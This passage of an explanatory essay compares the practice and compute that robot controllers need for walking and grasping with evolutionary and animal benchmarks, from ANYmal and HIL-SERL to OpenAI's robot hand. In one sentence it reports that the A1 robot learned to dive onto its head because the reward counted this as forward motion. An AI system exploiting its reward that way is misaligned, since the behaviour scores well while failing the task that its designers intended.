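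The 10⁴¹ figure may also be too low. Cotra notes that it leaves out any computation that took place before neurons evolved. Sempere (2022), in *A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report*, objects that it covers the animals' nervous systems but not their environment, which a computer would also have to simulate. One reader replied that very long training in fairly simple games might be enough. That may be enough for abstract reasoning, but training a robot to walk and grasp requires realistic friction and contact. Even for ANYmal, simulating the physics took longer than running the controller.

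### Would evolution succeed again?

All these estimates assume that a search as large as evolution's would normally succeed, which Shulman and Bostrom question. Even if intelligent life arose on only one in 10¹⁰⁰⁰ planets with life, the inhabitants of that planet would find that evolution had produced them, just as they would if it arose on nearly every such planet. We may therefore be unable to tell from our own existence whether the search was easy. If it was hard, engineers who copied it would have to simulate a vast number of planets before one succeeded.

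How serious this is depends on an unresolved question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the Self-Indication Assumption, people should favor theories on which more observers like them exist. This strongly supports the view that intelligence evolves easily, almost regardless of the biological evidence, which some people find hard to accept. Under the Self-Sampling Assumption, people should reason as if they were a random member of all observers. Every observer comes from a planet where evolution produced intelligence, so coming from such a planet doesn't show whether intelligence evolves easily. Answering that requires evidence that observers were not bound to find.

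Abilities that evolved outside our own ancestry are evidence of that kind, because humans would have existed whether or not those abilities had evolved. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses lived at least 560 million years ago and was a tiny worm-like animal with a very simple nervous system. Octopuses later evolved large nervous systems, memory and tool use. Crows, whose line separated from ours about 300 million years ago, make tools, and one called Betty bent a straight wire into a hook to lift a bucket of food out of a tube.

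The timing of human evolution also suggests how many very unlikely steps intelligence may have required. Suppose there were several, each of which would normally take longer than a planet stays habitable. On the rare planets where all of them happen in time, they tend to be spaced fairly evenly, with a similar gap between the last step and the end of habitability. Earth took about 4.5 billion years to produce people and may have had 1.1 billion habitable years left. With seven such steps, only about a fifth of successful planets would have finished this early, so there were probably not many more than seven. If the gaps were around a billion years, there was room for perhaps one such step in the 600 million years since the first neurons.

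The objection is much weaker for movement than for human intelligence. Flight evolved separately in insects, birds and bats, and none of them are our ancestors. Octopus arms and elephant trunks handle objects without any of the anatomy of a human hand. We would not expect so many independent successes if controlling a body were extraordinarily hard to evolve. They could still all depend on the same lucky early step, since Shulman and Bostrom say that nervous systems evolved only once. But robot engineers already have artificial neurons, so this would matter to them only if real neurons do something important that artificial ones cannot.

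## Walking robots: minutes on a graphics chip, hours on a real body

Walking is now one of the quickest skills to train in a robot. In 2021, training the four-legged robot ANYmal to walk in simulation took less than 20 minutes on one graphics card. In 2022, two teams at Berkeley each trained a four-legged robot to walk with an hour or less of practice on its real body. Humanoids have since become about as quick to train in simulation as ANYmal was. But as of 2024, animals still ran faster, further and over rougher ground than robots, and more training would close only part of that gap.

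### Training in simulation, step by step

Rudin and colleagues placed 4,096 copies of ANYmal on one large simulated map made up of eight-metre squares. Each square was flat, sloping or rough, or had stairs or scattered obstacles. Each copy got a random direction and speed to follow for up to 20 seconds, and a single neural network controlled all of them.

Fifty times a second, the network received each copy's velocity and tilt, the positions and speeds of its joints, the network's own previous output and the height of the ground at 108 points around the robot. It returned a target angle for every joint. A fixed formula then pulled each joint towards its target, much as a spring would, and the simulator calculated how the robot moved. The main part of the reward was for following the commanded speed:

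speed reward = exp(−(speed error)² ÷ 0.25)

A copy moving at the right speed got the full reward. One that was off by half a metre per second got 37% of it, and one that was off by a full metre per second got 2%. Because a poor attempt still earns more than a worse one, the learner can improve even before it can walk.

After every 24 steps, or about half a second, the procedure updated the network. A second network, called the critic, had learned to predict how much reward would follow from each situation. The update made an action more likely if it led to more reward than the critic predicted, and less likely if it led to less. This method, proximal policy optimisation (PPO), also limits how far one update can change the controller.

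The terrain got harder as the copies improved. A copy that walked off the edge of its square started on a harder one next time, and a copy that covered less than half its target distance started on an easier one. After 500 updates the controller could cross slopes and go down stairs, and after 1,000 there were copies on the hardest level of every terrain.

To prepare the controller for a real robot, Rudin and colleagues varied the ground friction by a factor of 2.5, added noise to the sensor readings at the level they had measured on the hardware, and gave the simulated robots shoves that changed their speed by up to a metre per second. They then ran the trained network on the physical ANYmal without further training.

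Adding more copies speeds up training only to a point. If the amount of data per update stays the same, having more copies means collecting a shorter stretch of experience from each. When that stretch falls below about half a second, the method can no longer connect actions with their consequences. With too few copies, the data become repetitive. The best compromise was 2,048 to 4,096 copies.

The earlier estimate of 1.4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP for ANYmal's training leaves out the physics simulation. The graphics card, an RTX A6000, has a peak speed of about 39 trillion FLOP/s, so it could have done at most 4.7 × 10¹⁶ FLOP in 20 minutes, physics included. The true total is probably well below that, because programs rarely keep a chip running at its peak. (*A Walk in the Park* gives ANYmal's practice as 80 hours, a tenth of what Rudin and colleagues' own settings imply.)

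The 20 minutes also cover only one training run. The controller always settled on a trot, but often with flaws such as a dragging leg. Rudin and colleagues adjusted the reward until the gait was good enough for the real robot. Cassie, a two-legged robot, walked only after they added a reward for standing on one foot. The final reward therefore reflects what the researchers learned from watching earlier runs.

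### Learning on a real body

A team with one physical robot can't collect experience in 4,096 places at once, so it has to learn more from each step. The two Berkeley teams did this in different ways, both using the Unitree A1, a small four-legged robot.

In *DayDreamer*, Wu, Escontrela and colleagues (2022) trained a robot's controller mostly inside a learned world model, a neural network that predicts what will happen, and how much reward will follow, if the robot takes a given action. Each practice sequence starts from a moment in the robot's recorded data. The controller chooses actions while the model predicts the next 16 steps, or 0.8 seconds, and training favours actions that lead to more predicted reward. A graphics card can run thousands of these sequences in parallel while the real robot keeps moving and collecting data to correct the model.

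The robot started on its back. It rolled over within five minutes, stood up about 20 minutes later and was walking after about an hour. With a standard method that has no world model, the robot learned to roll over in the same time, but not to stand or walk. Wu and colleagues then repeatedly knocked the robot over with a pole. After ten more minutes of learning, it could withstand light pushes and quickly get up after hard ones. These times come from a single training run.

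*A Walk in the Park* used no world model and learned more from each remembered step. Methods of this kind normally update the critic once per step, but this paper updated it 20 times in the twentieth of a second between actions. So many updates tend to make the critic too optimistic and too closely fitted to the few steps it has seen. Rescaling the signals inside the network largely prevented this. In simulation, with 20 updates per step, the A1 needed about 30,000 steps to reach its target speed without the rescaling and clearly fewer with it.

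The real robot needed about 20,000 steps, or 17 minutes of practice. It was inching forward after five minutes, and after ten it was taking large steps but losing its balance. At 15 minutes it had settled on a more cautious gait that kept it upright. The team repeated the training on a soft mattress, on a lawn, on a hiking trail and in bark about a foot deep, where the robot learned to kick its front legs free. Training took about 20 minutes in each place.

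A rough calculation shows how this method trades computation for experience. Suppose each update uses 256 remembered steps and two critic networks of 80,000 weights each, which are common settings. Learning from one remembered step takes about 8 FLOP per weight:

20,000 steps × 20 updates × 256 remembered steps × 160,000 weights × 8 FLOP ≈ 1.3 × 10¹⁴ FLOP

That is about a tenth of the computation estimated for ANYmal's networks, but the A1 learned from about 7,000 times fewer steps of experience, so its training used roughly 700 times as much computation per step.

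Both robots also had help. In *A Walk in the Park*, the A1's joints could move only within a narrow range around a standing pose. When the team removed this restriction in simulation, the robot made no progress. The real robot also used a ready-made controller to get up after falls, so its 17 minutes of practice don't include any training that controller needed. The team also had to correct the reward early on because the robot had learned to dive onto its head, which the reward counted as moving forward.

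Wu and colleagues' robot had to learn to get up by itself, but it was rewarded in stages, first for being the right way up, then for bringing its hips, shoulders and knees into a standing position, and only then for moving forward. The joint limits and the staged reward confined the search to movements that were likely to work, much as an evolved prior would.

Short training on a real body also produces a narrow skill. The 20-minute controllers each learned on one surface. *A Walk in the Park* cites an earlier controller for the same robot, by Kumar and colleagues, that could walk on many kinds of ground without further training. That controller had learned from 1.2 billion simulated steps, or about four and a half months of experience.

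### Humanoids

A humanoid is harder to control because it has more joints to coordinate and only two feet to balance on. In *FastTD3* (May 2025), Seo, Sferrazza and colleagues presented a method that reuses old experience from many simulated robots. It learned a range of simulated humanoid tasks in under three hours each on one graphics card. They also ran a controller trained this way on a real Booster T1. They believe this was the first documented use of such a method on a full-size humanoid.

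By December, Seo and colleagues had cut a walking controller's training time to 15 minutes for both the T1 and another humanoid, the Unitree G1. The robots learned on flat and rough ground while the simulator varied their mass, friction and reaction delay and pushed them every five to ten seconds. When the pushes came every one to three seconds, PPO struggled but the new method still learned quickly.

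Reward formulas for humanoids often have more than 20 terms. Seo and colleagues needed fewer than ten, including ones for lifting the feet to a set height, keeping the torso upright and not crossing the feet. The penalties started small and grew as the robots learned to go longer without falling. The training also used mirror images of the robots' experience, so that what they learned on one side carried over to the other.

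To teach humanoids more than walking, researchers use motion tracking, which rewards the controller for matching recordings of people walking, dancing, crouching and so on. One such system, SONIC, trained on 611 hours of recorded movement, about a tenth of the time a person is awake in a year. Training took seven days on 128 graphics cards.

*SuperMimic* (Liao, Shao and colleagues, 2026) surpassed SONIC's tracking score after three hours of training on one graphics card, using less than half as much recorded movement. Its controller failed on 25 of 129,514 test motions, compared with 179 for SONIC's. After 9.8 hours on two cards, it failed on none. The controller also performed acrobatic movements on a real G1.

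The saving comes from a world model, as in *DayDreamer*, except that this one learns from a simulator. The world model runs more than ten times faster than the simulator. It also lets the training procedure calculate how a small change in each joint command would affect the reward up to 32 steps later, which PPO has to estimate by trying many slightly different actions. Even when PPO was trained inside the same world model, it needed about 64 times as many imagined steps to reach its best score. One world model works for all the recordings because they involve the same body and the same physics.

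SONIC used about 7,200 times as many card-hours. Liao and colleagues calculate that the faster card and the smaller set of recordings could explain only a small part of the gap. The first system to acquire a skill can therefore use thousands of times more compute than the skill requires. Training times may fall further. *Fast Muscle-Driven Whole-Body Motion Tracking with a Differentiable World Model* (2026) builds on InstantTrack, a method for the G1 that takes 15 minutes on one card. Comparing that with three hours would require knowing how many motions each controller learned.

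A tracking controller can perform many movements, such as reproducing a dance or recovering the robot's balance, but something else must choose the movement, for example when the robot needs to step around a puddle. Liao and colleagues have begun to add other kinds of command, such as a walking speed, and describe that work as preliminary.

### Soccer after 140 simulated years

In soccer, a robot has to choose its movements while an opponent interferes. Skild AI's *Physical Self-Play* (2026) reports that S1, a robot foundation model the company introduced that August, learned the game in simulation by playing against recent versions of itself, so its opponents improved as it did. Scoring was its only objective, but it also learned to dribble past a defender, shield the ball and tackle, none of which was directly rewarded. After 140 simulated years, Skild AI transferred the controller to a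 real humanoid.

Before self-play, S1 practised drills such as kicking and dribbling at different speeds, according to Humanoids Daily's *Skild AI’s S1 Learns Soccer* (2026). Each drill had its own reward and a human movement to follow. S1 had also trained on videos of people, teleoperation and other data before any soccer training. The claim that it learned soccer without demonstrations therefore applies only to the self-play.

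If the 140 years are continuous play, they amount to 1.2 million hours, or 210 years of waking time, about 1,500 times as much practice as ANYmal had. Skild AI says the model could barely walk in its first simulated months and couldn't get up after a fall until it was "college-aged". That would be odd if the robot had already practised dribbling, so the 140 years may include the dribbling drills.

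Wu and colleagues' A1 learned to get from its back to its feet in about 25 minutes. It had the advantage of four legs, but its reward function also gave it credit for each stage of getting up. During self-play, S1 could benefit from getting up only if doing so eventually led to a goal. Much of its extra practice may have gone into discovering steps that a more detailed reward would have reinforced directly.

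How well S1 plays is unclear, because Skild AI has published no match results or success rates. The company has shown it playing against people and other robots, and *Skild AI teaches S1 robot to play soccer* (Takahashi, 2026) reports some passing in early four-player games. Humanoids Daily notes that the company also has not disclosed how much computation it used. Robot soccer is still at an early stage. Two full teams of eleven humanoids first played each other in July 2026, and The Next Web's *Robots swept RoboCup 2026, and they’re coming for the human World Cup* describes the gap to human players as still huge.

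The table lists the resources used to train each controller. The compute figures are upper limits, calculated by multiplying the chips' peak speed in ordinary 32-bit arithmetic by the training time. Including the chips' special circuits for multiplying matrices could raise SuperMimic's limit about fifteenfold.

| Controller | Practice | Most compute possible (FLOP) | Built-in help | Breadth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
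| ANYmal | 819 simulated hours | 5 × 10¹⁶ | Motor model, graded terrain, tuned reward | Walking on five kinds of terrain |
| A1, *DayDreamer* | 1 real hour | Unknown | Staged reward | Getting up and walking |
| A1, *A Walk in the Park* | 17 real minutes | 8 × 10¹⁵ | Narrow joint range, separate controller for getting up | Walking, trained separately for each surface |
| G1 and T1, walking | 15 minutes of parallel simulation | 7 × 10¹⁶ | Reward of fewer than ten terms | Walking on rough ground while pushed |
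| SONIC | 7 days of parallel simulation | 7 × 10²¹ | 611 hours of human movement | Copying a large library of movements |
| SuperMimic | 3 hours, simulated and imagined | 7 × 10¹⁷ | 265 hours of human movement | Copying a large library of movements |
| S1, soccer | 140 simulated years | Undisclosed | Pretrained model, drills based on human movement | Soccer, mostly one against one |

### Animal and robot runners, part by part

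Robots that practise this much still don't run as well as animals, which suggests that training isn't the only obstacle. In *Why animals can outrun robots*, Burden, Libby and colleagues (2024) asked whether the hardware is to blame instead. They divided runners into five parts and compared the best biological and engineered versions of each. The table gives their main findings for runners heavier than a kilogram.

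| Part | Animals' advantage | Machines' advantage |
|---|---|---|
| Power | Fat provides about 50 times as much usable energy per kilogram as a battery | Batteries deliver more power per kilogram, and a fuel tank refills about ten times faster than an animal can digest food |
| Frame | Bone has a fine internal structure that resists cracks | For its density, carbon fibre is 3 to 5 times as stiff as bone and about 10 times as strong |
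| Actuation | Muscle produces 2 to 5 times the torque per kilogram of a motor without gears | Motors produce at least 10 times the power per kilogram and can be over 90% efficient, compared with about 30% for muscle |
| Sensing | A person has about 250,000 touch and stretch receptors, while a robot has a handful of sensors | Strain gauges can detect much smaller deformations |
| Control | Brains have far more neurons and connections than artificial networks of spiking neurons | Signals arrive at least 1,000 times sooner through a cable than through a nerve |

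Engineers can offset muscle's advantage in torque with suitable gears and springs. Having more neurons may not help much with running, since some parasitic wasps fly, feed and find hosts with fewer than 400. Burden and colleagues conclude that, with few exceptions, engineered parts perform as well as biological ones or better.

They therefore attribute most of the gap to integration, or how the parts work together. A stronger motor is also heavier, for example, so the frame has to carry more and the battery runs down sooner. Parts can also do together what none of them does alone, as when a spring between a motor and a joint makes the force easier to control. Engineers have too many combinations to try them all, and few agreed measures of agility or robustness for judging the result.

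To support this, Burden and colleagues imagine a simulated runner with an unbreakable frame, ideal motors, perfect information and almost unlimited computing power. They suspect that it would still be less agile and robust than a real animal, a guess that researchers could test. *SuperMimic* suggests that, at least in simulation, a controller can now make a humanoid body copy almost any recorded human movement. It provides much less evidence about crossing ground that nobody has recorded a person crossing, where animals are furthest ahead.

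### What walking robots can match

On stairs, four-legged robots are close to what their bodies allow. ANYmal climbed 20-centimetre steps, which were near the limit of its legs' reach, so better training would not have let it climb much higher ones. Burden and colleagues describe animals running over obstacles taller than themselves and through mud, snow and rubble, while robots built for flat ground can at best plod over rough terrain.

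The fastest legged robots approach the speed of similar-sized animals on even ground, but in 2024 animals were still faster at every size. The difference was larger on loose or uneven surfaces. The real ANYmal's speed was capped at 0.6 metres per second, about half a person's normal walking speed.

Robots have made more progress in recovering from disturbances. The A1 learned to get up after a hard push in ten minutes, and the G1 can learn to walk while being shoved every few seconds. Burden and colleagues wrote that damage to a limb sharply reduces a robot's range and agility, whereas many lizards and insects shed a tail or leg on purpose and run on. Skild AI's controller for many bodies found a new gait within eight seconds of a robot losing its lower legs, which suggests that robots are catching up here too. They are still weak at carrying heavy loads, while a rhinoceros beetle can carry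 30 times its own weight without tiring.

Robots can match animals in energy use, though only under easy conditions. Ranger, a walking robot, covered 65 kilometres in 31 hours on a single battery charge. It used about half as much energy as a person would to move the same weight the same distance. But it needed a smooth track, and even a small rock might have tripped it.

Animals have more endurance than walking robots, and no amount of practice will change that. Exceptional athletes run hundreds of kilometres over several days on rough ground, stopping only to eat and rest. The robot Ranger uses half as much energy as a person of the same weight to cover the same distance, but its batteries hold about a fiftieth as much energy per kilogram as fat. It therefore travels roughly a twenty-fifth as far on a kilogram of battery as the person would on a kilogram of fat.

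## Grasping robots: learning by trial and error

Robots have needed far more practice to learn to pick things up than to learn to walk. The A1 learned to walk in 17 minutes of real-world practice, while Google's robot arms spent at least 800 hours learning to lift objects out of a bin. By 2024, an arm could learn in two and a half hours to plug in a cable, but it started with demonstrations and a person corrected its mistakes.

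### Contact, friction and all-or-nothing rewards

A walking robot mostly touches the ground, and pushes against it in a similar way at every step. A gripper has to handle objects of many shapes, weights and materials. Two fingers that each press on an object with force N can hold up a weight of at most

2 × μ × N

where μ is the friction coefficient, a measure of how well the fingers and the object grip each other. If μ is half as large, the fingers have to press twice as hard, and a camera cannot measure μ. It also cannot see the far side of an object, or the parts that the fingers cover.

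Simulators model contact poorly. Andrychowicz, Baker and colleagues at OpenAI explain in *Learning Dexterous In-Hand Manipulation* (2018) that their simulator treated fingers and objects as rigid, although real fingertips deform. They did not use the robot hand's touch sensors, because the readings also depended on temperature and air pressure and would have been hard to simulate. On the real hand, objects sometimes caught on a screw hole that the simulated hand did not have.

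Rewards are also rarer in grasping. ANYmal received part of its reward for walking at nearly the right speed, but an arm that closes its gripper a centimetre from a cup gets no reward, just like an arm that never moves. If a grasp takes five correct choices in a row, and random movement gets each one right a tenth of the time, the arm would succeed once in 100,000 attempts, or about once every twelve days at ten seconds an attempt.

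### Google's robot arms

Google's first large experiment avoided this problem by simplifying the task. *Learning Hand-Eye Coordination for Robotic Grasping with Deep Learning* (Levine, Pastor and colleagues, 2016) used between 6 and 14 robot arms, each with a bin of household and office objects. The gripper always pointed straight down and always closed at the end of an attempt, so the robot only had to choose the gripper's position and angle. Random choices succeeded 10% to 30% of the time, which provided enough successful grasps to learn from.

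The arms made about 800,000 attempts in two months. After each one, the system checked whether the fingers had closed completely and compared pictures of the bin taken before and after the arm dropped whatever it was holding. From these results, a neural network learned to predict the probability that a proposed movement would end in a successful grasp, given the current camera image.

To choose a movement, the program sampled 64 candidates and kept the six with the best predictions. It then sampled 64 more that resembled those six, for three rounds in all. The program repeated this process two to five times a second, each time with a new image, so the arm could adjust if an object moved.

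On objects it had not trained with, the arm failed on 20% of attempts, compared with 35% for a hand-designed system with a depth camera and 69% for random movement. When the arm had to empty a bin, its failure rate over 30 attempts fell from 47.5% after training on the first eighth of the data to 25% with half of the data and 17.5% with all of it. The later attempts in the training data were also longer and more successful, so the improvement may not have come from quantity alone.

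The network evaluated only where the gripper would end up, so it could not plan to push an object into a better position first. *QT-Opt* (Kalashnikov, Irpan and colleagues, 2018) let the controller choose every small movement, when to open and close the gripper, and when to stop, with up to 20 decisions per attempt. The controller received a reward of 1 for lifting an object and a penalty of 0.05 for each step before the end.

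With this much freedom, random movement succeeded too rarely to learn from, so the team used a simple program to make the first attempts. It lowered the gripper at a random spot, closed it and raised it again, which worked 15% to 30% of the time. The learned controller took over once it could succeed half the time.

QT-Opt trains a network to estimate the value of each action, meaning the reward that should eventually follow from it:

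value of an action = immediate reward + 0.9 × value of the best next action

An action that ends the attempt with an object in the gripper is worth 1. The action before it is worth −0.05 + 0.9 × 1 = 0.85, and the one before that about 0.7. Earlier movements that made the lift possible, such as a push that separated two objects, therefore also get credit for it.

After 580,000 attempts, the controller picked up objects it had not seen before 87% of the time. Another 28,000 attempts, made with the latest version of the controller while it was still learning, raised this to 96%. The 2016 method scored 78% on the same test. The new controller knocked over a bottle to make it easier to grasp. When an experimenter pushed a tennis ball away, the new controller caught it in 28 of 38 attempts, compared with 4 of 25 for the older method.

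The variety of attempts mattered as well as their number. In simulation, Kalashnikov and colleagues trained one controller on 300,000 steps from the simple program, and it succeeded 20% of the time. A second, trained on 300,000 steps from a partly trained controller, succeeded 37% of the time. A third, trained on 150,000 steps from each source, succeeded 86% of the time. The simple program mostly made sensible movements, so its data contained too few examples of what happens after a bad one.

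Kalashnikov and colleagues report about 800 robot-hours of practice, roughly a seventh of the hours a person is awake in a year. That works out to one attempt every five seconds, which seems very fast for up to 20 decisions followed by a drop and a photograph. If all seven robots ran for 800 hours, the total was 5,600 robot-hours, or a more plausible 35 seconds per attempt.

The 2016 experiment's robot-hours have to be estimated. At five seconds each, its 800,000 attempts would have taken about 1,100 robot-hours. At 50 seconds each, they would have taken about 11,000. The slower rate comes from an earlier project by Pinto and Gupta, which made 50,000 attempts in 700 robot-hours. For comparison, a human infant touches objects for about 2,600 hours a year.

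### OpenAI's hand: a block and a Rubik's cube

At OpenAI, Andrychowicz and colleagues instead used simulation to train a five-fingered hand to turn a block on its palm to a target orientation. Each time the hand reached the target, it got a new one, until it dropped the block, ran out of time or completed 50 rotations. It earned reward for progress towards the target, with a bonus for reaching it and a penalty for dropping the block, which avoided the problem of an all-or-nothing reward.

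In a simulator with fixed physics, the hand needed about three years of simulated experience, around 32 times as much as ANYmal, although both learned with PPO. The resulting controller failed on the real hand, with a median of zero successful rotations.

The team then varied the simulation from one attempt to the next. They changed the size of the block by up to 5%, masses by up to 50% and friction by up to 30%, and added delays, sensor noise and small random pushes. Reaching the same performance in simulation now took about 100 years of simulated experience, which took 50 hours to compute instead of an hour and a half. The new controller managed a median of 13 rotations on the real hand, compared with 50, the maximum, in simulation.

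Randomisation required about 33 times as much practice because the controller had to cope with many versions of the task. A push that turns a heavy block may throw a light one off the palm. The controller does not receive the block's weight or friction as an input, so it has to adjust to how the block responds.

The network's memory made this possible. After the hand had handled a block for five seconds, the memory's contents were enough to predict with 80% accuracy whether the block was larger or smaller than average. A version without memory learned equally well when the physics were fixed, but after randomised training it achieved a median of only 3.5 rotations on the real hand.

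In *Solving Rubik's Cube with a Robot Hand*, Akkaya, Andrychowicz and colleagues (2019) used the same hand for a harder task. Ordinary software calculated which faces to turn, and the hand only had to carry out the moves. The training program widened the range of simulated conditions whenever the controller could handle the current range. This was faster than using a wide range from the beginning, which made the task too hard at first for the controller to make much progress.

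Training used about 13,000 years of simulated experience, or some 19,500 waking years, over several months. During that time the team also improved the simulator and changed the network's design, so the figure includes some experience used to develop the system. The 100 years for the block are from a single training run.

The best controller completed a scramble of 15 face rotations in 60% of trials, and one of 26 in 20%. Nearly every scrambled cube can be solved in fewer than 26 rotations. Both figures come from the same ten trials, so the 20% represents two successes. The cube contained sensors that measured the angle of each face. When the system had to judge the angles from camera images, the success rates fell to 20% and zero.

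Wider randomisation helped. On the block task, a controller from early in training averaged 1.4 rotations on the real hand. A controller from the same run averaged 13.3 after 14 days of training, and one that trained for longer on more hardware averaged 32. Akkaya and colleagues also found that the cube controller adapted as it worked. In simulation, its first flip of the whole cube took about 1.6 seconds longer than later flips in the same trial.

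The cube training ran on 64 V100 graphics cards, which at peak speed could have done about 10²² FLOP in four months, roughly the same as the limit for SONIC. This leaves out the physics simulation, which ran on 920 machines with 32 processor cores each. The block controller used eight graphics cards for 50 hours, or at most 2 × 10¹⁹ FLOP if they were also V100s.

It is hard to tell how much more efficient this kind of training has become. *EigenDEXplore* (2026) uses the typical postures of human hands to guide a simulated robot hand's exploration. The hand learned to turn a cube in 2 billion simulated frames, whereas OpenAI's 100 years of simulated training, at 12 decisions a second, amounted to about 38 billion decisions. But the *EigenDEXplore* hand averaged 12.3 successes in a row in simulation, compared with 43.4 for OpenAI's controller, and the two projects used different hands, objects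 and randomisation.

### Starting from demonstrations and corrections

Demonstrations reduce how much a robot has to search by showing it what success looks like. *Precise and Dexterous Robotic Manipulation via Human-in-the-Loop Reinforcement Learning* (Luo, Xu and colleagues, 2024) presents HIL-SERL, a system that learns directly on real robot arms. It starts with 20 to 30 demonstrations of a task and a vision network already trained on photographs. A classifier trained on about five minutes of examples recognises when the task is complete and gives the reward.

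The robot then practises while a person watches. When it gets stuck or is about to fail, the person briefly takes over with a hand-held control and corrects it. Each learning update draws half of its data from demonstrations and corrections, and half from the robot's own practice. The person intervenes often at first and rarely by the end.

Robots with one or two arms learned twelve tasks this way, including plugging memory into a motherboard, assembling parts of an IKEA shelf and flipping an object in a pan. Eleven tasks took between 1 and 2.5 hours each to learn, and fitting a flexible belt around two pulleys took six hours. Every controller succeeded in all 100 of its test attempts. Imitation learning had an average success rate of 49.7%, in most cases with a similar amount of human help. The controllers trained by reinforcement learning were also faster, taking 5.4 seconds per task compared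 with 9.6, because their training gave more reward for finishing sooner, whereas imitation copies the demonstrator's pace.

The robot needed human help to learn these tasks. It never succeeded on the three that Luo and colleagues had it try to learn without any demonstrations or corrections. With 200 demonstrations but no corrections, it flipped the object every time, inserted the memory 48% of the time and never assembled a car dashboard. Longer training might have changed some of these results, but the corrections clearly saved a lot of practice on the assembly tasks.

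HIL-SERL may work less well on other robots and tasks. *ReF-HIL* (2026) adapted HIL-SERL's public code to another robot arm and tested it on five different tasks, with 20 demonstrations for each. One of the success rates it reports for HIL-SERL is 16.7%. *ReF-HIL* presents a competing method, and its developers may have put less effort into tuning HIL-SERL than their own method. The result still suggests that HIL-SERL's perfect scores depended partly on the choice of tasks and on the skill of the people who set up the system.

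### Practising with a pretrained model

Physical Intelligence, a robotics company, started from much broader training. *$\pi^{*}_{0.6}$* (Amin, Aniceto and colleagues, 2025) describes a robot foundation model built from a model already trained on images and text. The company pretrained it on tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations from many kinds of robot, then gave it demonstrations of a particular task and let it practise on real robots.

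A second network estimates how many steps remain until the task is finished. If it predicts 1,000 steps, and 50 steps later it predicts 900, the robot has got 100 steps closer in 50, so its actions were better than expected. The training procedure labels actions as positive or negative according to how much better or worse than expected they turned out, and always labels human corrections as positive. The robot model learns from all the attempts and their labels. When the model runs, it receives the positive label as an instruction, so it tends to produce better actions.

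Practice more than doubled the number of tasks the robot successfully completed per hour when making espresso and folding varied laundry, and roughly halved its failure rate on both. Its success rate was above 90% on every task except varied laundry. The robot also made espresso drinks for 13 hours without a break.

Amin and colleagues measure this practice in attempts. Robots folding T-shirts and shorts made 300 attempts in each of two rounds, without human corrections, and the number of items they folded per hour rose by 50%. If every attempt took the full 200 seconds allowed, the two rounds took 33 robot-hours. Robots assembling boxes made 960 attempts per round, more than a third of them with human corrections. At ten minutes each, two rounds would take 320 robot-hours. Box output fell after the first round but had doubled by the end of the second.

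In a more specific test, the robot practised folding a T-shirt laid out in a way that often led it to finish with the collar facing down. After two rounds of 600 attempts, it folded the shirt correctly 97% of the time. This is a good use of trial and error because the robot could already fold shirts and only had to stop making one mistake.

The survey *Vision-Language-Action Models* (2026) says that reinforcement learning on deployed robots has recently become practical at scale, and cites this method. Other teams have since developed alternatives. *Hy-Embodied-0.5-VLA* (2026) argues that a positive or negative label is too weak a signal, and instead trains its model directly to prefer good actions over bad ones. It used three rounds of practice on two-armed tasks, including plugging in a USB connector with sub-millimetre precision.

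*Achieve What You Imagined* (2026) trains a robot model with feedback from a world model, which raised average success on four real tasks from 43.4% to 75.1%. The gains were uneven. Success on one cup task rose from 33.3% to 83.3%, but the robot still failed more than half the time when pushing a T-shaped block into place.

Large pretrained models also take time to respond, which matters when an object is moving. *Reinforcement Learning for Real-Time Vision-Language-Action Policies* (2026) accounts for this delay during practice and adds a small network that edits the large model's actions. The robots practised balancing a ball, kicking in table soccer and picking up moving objects. Pretraining can reduce the practice a robot needs, but a large pretrained model uses far more computation for each decision than a small controller like QT-Opt's, which has 1.2 million weights.

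### Practice, prior knowledge and breadth

The table compares these systems. The compute figures are again upper limits for the graphics cards.

| System | Practice at the task | Prior knowledge and help | Most compute possible (FLOP) | Skill reached |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Google's arms, 2018 | 800 robot-hours, possibly 5,600 | Program for the first attempts | Unknown | Lifts unseen objects from a bin, 96% |
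| OpenAI's hand, block, 2018 | 100 simulated years | Model of the hand, graded reward | 2 × 10¹⁹ | Median of 13 rotations of one block |
| OpenAI's hand, cube, 2019 | 13,000 simulated years | Models of hand and cube, graded reward, cube-solving software | About 10²² | Completes the hardest scrambles, 20% |
| HIL-SERL, 2024 | 1 to 6 hours per task | 20 to 30 demonstrations, corrections, vision network | 2 × 10¹⁸ | Twelve tasks, 100%, with separate training for each |
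| Physical Intelligence's model, 2025 | Up to 33 robot-hours for T-shirts, 320 for boxes | Tens of thousands of hours of demonstrations, image and text training, human labels | Unknown | Folds laundry, builds boxes and makes coffee, mostly above 90% |

HIL-SERL took 2.5 hours to learn to pick up a USB cable and plug it in. Google's arms practised grasping for at least 800 hours, 320 times as long, but they trained on about 1,000 objects and could then pick up new ones, while HIL-SERL learned to handle one cable and one socket. Google's total comes to between 48 minutes and 5.6 hours of practice per object. HIL-SERL's advantage per object is therefore much smaller than 320-fold and may not exist, although plugging in a cable requires more precision than picking up an object.

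The newer system, HIL-SERL, also needed more human attention than Google's arms, which ran unattended at night and at weekends. A person had to be ready to correct HIL-SERL throughout its practice. Physical Intelligence's robots still relied on people to judge whether each attempt had succeeded and to reset the scene.

Pretraining can increase the total amount of experience even when it shortens practice at each task. Tens of thousands of hours of pretraining might mean 20,000 at the low end, which is 25 times the 800 hours for Google's arms. If each new task took 33 hours of practice after pretraining and 800 without it, the pretraining would have to serve about 26 tasks before it saved any robot time overall. This is a rough illustration, because folding shirts is a different problem from emptying a bin and the 33 hours leave out the demonstrations of folding. But Amin and colleagues say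 their pretrained model can do many more tasks than the ones they tested, so it may well have passed that point.

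## Simulated rats and flies: animal bodies under learned control

A robot that moves worse than an animal may have a worse controller or just a different body. Simulated animals help to separate these explanations. Their limbs roughly match a real animal's in length, weight and joints, so if a simulated rat stumbles where a real one would not, the likely causes are the controller and errors in the simulator, and researchers can examine both.

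Simulation can also show that one part of a nervous system is enough to produce a behaviour, by modelling that part alone. Ijspeert (2026), in *Neuromechanical models deepen our understanding of animal motor control*, points out that disabling the part in an animal can show that the behaviour needs it, but seldom that it is enough. As in the comparison with honeybees, the simulation's result is only an upper limit on what a skill requires.

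### A virtual rat with four tasks

In *Deep neuroethology of a virtual rodent*, Merel, Aldarondo and colleagues (2019) built a simulated rat from measurements of laboratory animals. Its controller sends 38 signals to the joints and tendons. It receives the joint positions, balance signals, touch signals from the paws and a 64 × 64-pixel image from a camera on the head.

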